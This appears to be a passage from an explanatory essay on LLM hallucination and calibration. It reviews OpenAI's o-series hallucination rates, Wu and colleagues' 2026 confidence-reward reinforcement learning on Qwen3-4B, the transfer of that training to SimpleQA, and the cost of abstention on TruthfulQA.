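In 2025, OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 16% for its reasoning model o1 and, on the same evaluation, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, which are newer and more capable. The increase fits the incentive argument, but it also fits other explanations, because the three models differ in size, knowledge and much of their training.

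Reasoning itself is hard to blame, because training a model to reason evidently doesn't determine how often it guesses. In the SimpleQA comparison, o4-mini guessed far more often than gpt-5-thinking-mini, though both are reasoning models. Current models in Artificial Analysis's results also differ widely in how often they guess.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A better test of the incentive argument would change only the reward and keep the model and problems the same. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. The team, mostly from ByteDance, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open 4-billion-parameter model, on about 17,000 maths problems.

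Wu and colleagues first tried Kalai and colleagues' proposal almost literally. Each prompt stated a confidence threshold $t$ and the matching penalty for a wrong answer, and the reward followed that rule. This failed in preliminary experiments. The model abstained more as training went on, but its refusals hardly depended on the threshold. It refused too often even when the threshold was zero and wrong answers carried no penalty. The researchers think randomly varying the threshold made the reward too noisy to learn from. They show only the first 60 training steps, so longer training might have worked better.

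Their second method asks the model to state a confidence $p$ with every answer, and software decides afterwards whether to show the answer. At a threshold $t$, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1 and an abstention earns $2t-1$. This gives the model the same reasons to answer or abstain as the original penalty, but no reward falls below −1. The software shows the answer at thresholds up to $p$ and withholds it at higher ones. Averaging the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

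$$R = 2pv - p^2,$$

where $v$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Suppose the model has a 40% chance of being right. If it states 40%, its expected reward is 0.16. If it states 100%, its expected reward is −0.2. Whatever its chance of being right, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating that chance accurately. Greater accuracy still raises the reward, so a model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% has an expected reward of 0.36. Computing this reward requires a way to check whether the answer is right, but it doesn't require a rater to like the answer.

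The table compares this reward with an ordinary one that depends only on whether the answer is right. Accuracy is the share of right answers when the model always answers. Lower calibration error is better. AUROC here measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The maths test is BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems.

| Model | Accuracy, maths | Calibration error, maths | AUROC, maths | Accuracy, SimpleQA | Calibration error, SimpleQA | AUROC, SimpleQA |
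|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before this training | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.715 | 6.2% | 0.821 | 0.561 |
| With right-or-wrong reward | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.786 | not given | not given | not given |
| With confidence reward | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 | 5.8% | 0.459 | 0.704 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.706 | 43.8% | 0.098 | 0.838 |

The ordinary reward raised accuracy by 7.0 points and lowered calibration error by 7.2. When an overconfident model answers more questions correctly but states the same confidence, its calibration error falls by about as much as its accuracy rises. The two changes also matched to within a point on two easier maths competitions. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore seems to have left the model's stated confidence about as high as before, although that confidence became somewhat better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

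The confidence reward cut the error much more, without lowering accuracy. Both versions learned from their own output with the same reinforcement learning algorithm. This is good evidence that the reward matters and that training on the model's own output is not enough, as Kiegeland and Kreutzer's experiment with a constant reward had suggested for translation.

The researchers also examined the critic, a second network that the algorithm trains to predict how much reward an answer will earn. Its predictions had a calibration error of only 0.061 on the same maths problems. Training for correct answers can therefore produce a good estimate of when the model will succeed without teaching the model to put that estimate into words. The critic learned from answers marked right or wrong, much like a probe, so the result doesn't show that the model itself could use the information without further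 training.

Wu and colleagues say that their small Qwen model surpasses frontier models at handling uncertainty. Averaged over all thresholds, abstaining improved Qwen's ratio of right to wrong answers much more than GPT-5's, but the two models' calibration errors were about the same. Qwen had been trained specifically on maths, while GPT-5 was only prompted for its confidence. The test had only 100 problems, so small differences between models mean little.

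Other work supports this. Wu and colleagues cite two 2025 papers, by Damani and colleagues and by Stangel and colleagues, that had already replaced right-or-wrong rewards with rewards for accurate confidence. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) tried a related approach on longer texts. Reinforcement learning aimed at calibrated statements significantly improved both calibration and accuracy over SFT with the same aim. Adding reinforcement learning to training aimed only at factuality produced a smaller improvement. Both kinds of reinforcement learning use the model's own output, so the extra improvement probably came from the reward.

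### Does the habit transfer from maths to facts?

Maths suits this reward because a program can check the final answers. Hallucination about the world is harder to train against, so it matters whether a model that learns caution in maths also becomes cautious about facts. The SimpleQA results suggest that it partly does. The confidence reward improved calibration error and AUROC, although training included no factual questions and the model knew no more facts than before.

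The paper's abstract describes this calibration error as on par with Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is fair for Gemini, at 0.451, but Grok-4's error was much lower, at 0.307. The comparison is also too favorable to Qwen, whose accuracy was only 5.8%, because it could have had almost no calibration error by stating 6% confidence every time. Its error of 0.459 implies that its average stated confidence was still around 50%.

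If the model abstains whenever its confidence is below 50%, it gives a right answer or withholds a wrong one on 54.0% of SimpleQA questions, up from 14.2% before the training. These figures imply that wrong assertions fell from 80–86% of all questions to 40–46%. That is a large reduction for training on another subject, but a model that never answered would have scored 94% rather than 54.0%.

The critic transferred less well to SimpleQA, where its calibration error was 0.665, even though it had been the best estimator on the hard maths problems. It may have learned signs of error specific to mathematical reasoning, such as contradictions or guesswork, which rarely appear in a short answer about a person or date.

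### The cost of more caution

Even when abstention reduces false answers, it also reduces useful ones. In the version of RLHF without pretraining text, the instruction to say "I have no comment" when uncertain reduced false answers on *TruthfulQA* from 24.5% to 5.6%, but it reduced true and informative answers from 75.2% to 58.8%. That is about 19 fewer false answers and 16 fewer useful ones per 100 questions. If a useful answer earns one point, the instruction is worthwhile only when a false answer loses more than about 0.87 points.

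With the same instruction added, InstructGPT's false answers rose from 28.8% to 39.0%, and its useful answers fell by more than half. Ouyang and colleagues say that their RLHF models tend to give truthful but uninformative replies under this instruction. That is true of the version without pretraining text, but not of the result above. Asking a model trained with RLHF to be cautious doesn't necessarily make it more reliable.

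When a model states its confidence, fewer useful answers are lost to refusal because users can choose their own threshold for accepting an answer. Someone looking for ideas might accept 20% confidence, while a doctor might want 95%. Wu and colleagues extend this to the steps of a solution, so that the software can highlight a doubtful step and leave the rest in place. This is difficult because their training data only include labels for whether the final answer is right.

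They therefore tried treating the lowest confidence among the steps as the confidence of the whole answer. Training then favours low confidence on the weakest step over moderate confidence on every step. The AUROC for individual steps rose from 0.617 in the original model to 0.788 in the trained model, with GPT-5 judging which steps were right. The trained model's average calibration error across steps was still 0.258, so its confidence would often be too high even in this favourable setting.

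### Which results separate the two views?

The best-known comparisons change too many things at once. InstructGPT added demonstrations, training on its own output and a reward to GPT-3, so the drop in hallucination is consistent with every proposed cause. Comparing hallucination rates across o1, o3 and o4-mini has the same problem. The comparison of GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training isolates the effect of post-training better, but it measures confidence in multiple-choice answers, not how often the model invents facts.

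Experiments that change only the reward are more informative. Wu and colleagues' result supports the alignment view's claim that the target matters, and the comparison of InstructGPT versions with and without pretraining text is consistent with that claim. They also weaken the prediction that training on the model's own output is enough. The SFT model's 7.8% rate of invented content, however, supports the defect view's reliance on good demonstrations, at least when the model has a source to work from.

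The failed threshold experiment fits neither view well. In theory, its reward favored abstaining over guessing at the right threshold, and the prompt explained the rule. The model still didn't learn when to abstain, while an equivalent incentive in a different form worked much better. Training therefore needs both a correct target and a procedure that makes it learnable.
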